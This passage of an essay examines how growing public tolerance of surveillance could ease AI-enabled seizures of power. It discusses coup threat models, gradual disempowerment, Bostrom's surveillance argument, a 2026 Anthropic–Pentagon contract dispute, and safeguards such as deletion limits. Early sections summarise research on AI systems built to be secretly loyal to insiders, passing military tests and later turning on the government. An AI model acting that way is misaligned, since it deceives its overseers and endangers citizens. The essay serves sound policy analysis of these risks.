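5. A public that tolerates monitoring lets governments and companies build the equipment and the records before anyone misuses them.

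If all five premises are true, norm drift makes it easier to seize power with AI, whatever the people who installed the cameras intended. The first premise has plenty of historical support, the second and third are mostly forecasts, and researchers have measured something close to the fourth.

### Ten helpers or a thousand

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the Stasi had tapped phones for years. The government had police and troops ready, but they let the march pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and lawmakers got in and voted against the decree within about three hours.

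Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could remove this protection. They describe several routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. People at an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, pass the army's tests, and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else. Davidson also discusses the work in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

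A plotter who needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail. Suppose each recruit has a 1 percent chance of refusing or talking, independently of the others, and one such person is enough to stop the plot. With 1,000 recruits, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 recruits it is 37 percent, and with ten it is 90 percent. Real recruits take their cue from each other, so large plots succeed more often than this.

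*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plot a takeover. Governments look after citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. If AI does the work and taxes on AI companies fund the government, it can neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Competition could push institutions this way even if nobody wants the result, because those that wait for human decisions may fall behind those that don't.

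It is unclear how far AI could replace the people needed to seize power. Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, but they did not stop hiring. A coup also needs somebody to occupy buildings and arrest people, which software can't do without robots or weapons. A plotter would need AI that obeys illegal orders every time. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

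The slower scenario has a different weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it, such as Kulveit and colleagues', assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But people who lose jobs or influence may vote for politicians who slow AI down, and the American votes against data centers suggest that some people already want this.

### If rulers need nobody, does protest still work?

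The third premise is the weakest. Strikes work because they cost money, but a government whose economy runs on AI would lose little from one. Crowds work partly because soldiers hesitate to shoot at them, but autonomous weapons may fire anyway. If Kulveit and colleagues' scenario played out fully, public resistance would therefore become *less* effective. The premise is most plausible for a transition period in which AI can already replace enough soldiers and clerks for a takeover but the economy still needs people who could strike. Nobody knows whether such a period would occur or how long it would last.

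Some political scientists doubt that the public was ever the main check on seizures of power. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that officers tend to back whichever side they expect other officers to back, so a coup can succeed or fail with few civilians involved. In Seoul, members of parliament defeated martial law, but crowds outside the building had made it harder for soldiers to keep the lawmakers out, and the lawmakers knew that many people supported them. It's hard to say what either the lawmakers or the public would have achieved alone.

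Even if elites decide the outcome, monitoring still matters, because a plotter can monitor them. At the earlier estimate of about $198 a person, transcribing and summarizing a year of speech from 1,000 legislators, judges and generals would cost less than $200,000, assuming the plotter can record them. The plotter could learn who is wavering, who is talking to whom, and who has something to hide. Public attitudes matter somewhat here too, because mostly the same laws protect judges' phones and everyone else's from government surveillance.

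### What a new ruler can't record

The best evidence for the fourth premise is the Chinese study of facial recognition and unrest, although its estimate is imprecise. However, large crowds have gathered despite the cameras, as in Budapest.

Monitoring can also help the public resist a seizure of power. Citizens film police officers, auditors read officials' emails, and a log of database searches can reveal an officer who is tracking a former partner. People planning a coup have more to fear from such records than most people do. This is a good reason to monitor those in power, but it doesn't justify monitoring everyone else. Search logs let the public check how police use a database of car journeys, for example, but officials who control both may delete the logs and keep using the database to track people.

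One objection to the fifth premise is that an autocrat doesn't need public approval, just as the Stasi didn't need East Germans' votes. AI strengthens this objection, because a new ruler could add face recognition to existing cameras within days, however the public felt about it beforehand. But the objection applies better to generals than to elected leaders. An elected leader who dismantles checks over several years has to keep winning elections during that time, and widespread anger about surveillance could hurt their chances.

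People who seize power can't go back and monitor what happened before the takeover, so they have records of who attended which meeting or visited which clinic only if somebody kept them at the time. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register that included people's religion. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers used it to find Jews, a purpose the officials who compiled it had not intended. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians also point to other causes, including the type of occupation government, so the register accounts for only part of the difference.

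Companies now hold far more detailed records than that register. According to TeachPrivacy's *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2026), which introduces a law review article, pervasive data collection greatly strengthens authoritarian power. The American backlash against license-plate readers shows that the public can change its mind after the equipment is installed. But the backlash took years to develop, and anyone who seized power during that time would have had a national database of car journeys ready to use.

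### Could a dictatorship last longer?

A ten-year dictatorship is a disaster, but people can recover from it. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked what might make one last much longer, drawing on the Soviet Union and China, where totalitarian rule softened after Stalin and Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that, on Caplan's account, news of better conditions elsewhere gave later leaders the knowledge and incentive to change course.

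*What the Future Holds*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, argues that a regime lasts if it can find loyal successors. But while free countries exist, the regime has to let possible successors learn about the outside world, or it will fall behind its rivals. What they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore regards a world government, which would leave no free country to compare with, as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological one.

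AI that reads everything rising officials write and say could help a ruler identify a future reformer decades before that person gains power. Human secret police can do some of this, but they are also a threat to the leadership. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, the other Soviet leaders arrested the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, whom they feared. A ruler who used AI for this work might not need a security chief.

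East Germany's collapse is a reason not to overstate how much surveillance helps a government stay in power. The country had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, yet its government fell within weeks once it became clear that Soviet troops would not defend it. Surveillance couldn't supply the foreign backing or the money that the regime lacked. It might do more for a government that has plenty of both.

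### What if we need the surveillance?

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity might need extensive surveillance to survive. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, deterrence would fail, because among billions of people a few would want to use one, and punishing them afterwards would be too late. The police would have to stop every attempt in advance.

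One illustration is a "freedom tag," a necklace with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI would check for signs of danger. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." It makes the conditional claim that a world able to survive any black ball would need very effective preventive policing and a way to solve the worst problems of international coordination. If that's right, a public that refuses all new monitoring could be dangerous, and some drift in norms toward accepting more of it might be welcome.

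Whether the benefit outweighs the risk of dictatorship depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the surveillance, *r* the share of that risk it would remove, *q* the chance that it leads to a lasting dictatorship, and *k* how bad the dictatorship would be compared with the catastrophe. Ignoring everyday costs, the surveillance is worthwhile only if

*p* × *r* > *q* × *k*.

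As a made-up example, suppose *p* is 2 percent, *r* is a half, *q* is 1.5 percent and *k* is a half. The left side is 1 percent and the right side is 0.75 percent, so the surveillance is worth having. If some countries refuse to take part and *r* falls to a quarter, the left side drops to 0.5 percent and the surveillance is no longer worth having.

Much of the disagreement is about *r*. Surveillance that covers only some countries leaves many places where people could make weapons unwatched, while surveillance that covers all of them comes close to the world government that Caplan fears. Governments could also monitor dangerous materials instead of everybody, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. That might remove much of the risk from engineered viruses without recording private conversations, though it wouldn't help against a weapon made from ordinary materials.

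### A supplier refuses

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, the people who make the AI may be able to refuse in their place. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested this.

The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

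The Pentagon held that the government, not a technology company, makes military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The two sides still failed to agree on a clause forbidding such surveillance.

"Lawful" use covers more than many people would guess. As Amodei pointed out, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. If norm drift leads judges or legislators to permit more monitoring, an "any lawful use" contract will also permit more, without anyone signing a new one.

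Hegseth responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April a federal appeals court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the label (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

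OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The contract allows "all lawful purposes," subject to limits that mostly refer to existing law. Days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also says the contract keeps today's surveillance laws as the standard even if those laws change. If a court would enforce it that way, this clause protects against the drift that "any lawful use" allows.

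Outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's assurances. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the original ones "misleading at best," and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof. OpenAI had already addressed such doubts by saying that it runs the models on its own cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff, and could end the contract. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

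More than 100 Google workers asked their company for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google signed in May despite these efforts.

Polls mostly favored Anthropic's side. In a survey of 1,976 adults for ITIF (2026), taken two days before the deadline, 53 percent said companies should have the right to restrict their AI from uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found in March that nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. In a poll for Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, 66 percent opposed letting the government force companies to give unrestricted access for analyzing Americans' personal data, and 53 percent opposed it for military operations. People evidently objected more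 to monitoring Americans than to military use. But 56 percent of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so the results partly reflect first reactions to a pollster's description.

The courts have disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront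 enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by late November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Letting suppliers decide is open to serious objections. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count the leaders of AI companies among the people who might seize power. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which makes a secretly loyal system from any one of them less dangerous. Having several suppliers also makes one supplier's refusal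 less effective, because another can take over.

That is roughly what happened here. Anthropic kept Claude out of uses it objected to, but the Pentagon had a replacement within about a day and eight suppliers within nine weeks. The refusal may still have had some effect, since it drew attention to purchased data just before OpenAI strengthened its contract on that point. Other companies also saw that refusing could be expensive. Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

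### Safeguards for a public that has stopped worrying

Some safeguards work only while the public is worried, but others last until someone actively removes them. The table compares the two kinds, assuming people gradually stop minding the monitoring.

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | What norm drift does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant rule tied to expectations of privacy | Judges who think people still expect privacy | Can weaken it without any change in the law |
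| Warrant rule written into a statute | Police who comply and courts that enforce it | Little, until legislators amend it |
| Expiry date | Legislators willing to let the power lapse | Makes renewal easy |
| Deletion limit | Software that deletes on schedule, and someone to check | May lengthen the limit, but can't restore deleted records |
| Ban on a use | Someone able to detect and punish violations | Weakens enforcement before the text changes |
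| Independent audit | Access for auditors, and someone who acts on their findings | Makes the findings easier to ignore |
| Refusal by a company or its staff | Enough refusers that nobody can replace them | Makes refusal rarer and more expensive |

Warrant rules tied to expectations of privacy are the most vulnerable to shifting norms, because the legal standard itself changes as norms do. A statute that specifies what it protects, such as location data bought from a company, avoids this weakness but may not cover technologies its drafters didn't foresee.

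Expiry dates on monitoring powers are a weaker safeguard than they seem. A divided legislature may let a power lapse through inaction, but legislators who have grown comfortable with it will vote to keep it, as Congress did with most of the Patriot Act.

A ban on using facial recognition leaves the cameras in place, so it works only if somebody can stop the people who control them from breaking it. The European Union's ban on most live facial recognition by police took effect in February 2025. The following month, Hungary authorized facial recognition to identify people at banned marches. Whether this breaks the EU rule depends partly on how quickly the system works. The government most likely to break a ban may also be the one responsible for enforcing it. A ban on installing the equipment is harder to break quietly because somebody has to put up the cameras.

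Audits matter because they expose abuse, and exposure kept tolerance lower in the earlier step model. They work best when the official under investigation can't dismiss the auditor. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, in a single night. Audits could hold up better as norms drift if a bad result had automatic consequences, such as shutting off police access to a database until the police fix the problem. Without such consequences, a bad result will change nothing once the public no longer cares.

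Refusal by engineers and executives depends on their own norms, which can drift just as judges' norms can. AI also reduces the number of staff whose refusal would matter. A contract clause that keeps today's rules in force is a better safeguard than an employee's conscience, provided outsiders can find out whether the government is following it.

Deletion limits are probably the rules most likely to last as norms shift, and they also offer some protection after a takeover. New Hampshire gives police three minutes to delete scans of license plates that aren't on a wanted list, so someone who seized power there would find almost no history of innocent people's journeys. A five-year archive would hold about 60 times as many days of records as a 30-day one. Later legislators can extend the limit, but they can't recover records that have already been deleted. The protection fails if a vendor or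 another police force has kept a copy, so the limit has to cover everyone who receives the data. It also doesn't stop a new ruler from starting to record at once. For people whose safety depends on nobody knowing where they went, even 30 days of records may be too many, and the cautious choice is to put no cameras outside places like clinics and party offices.
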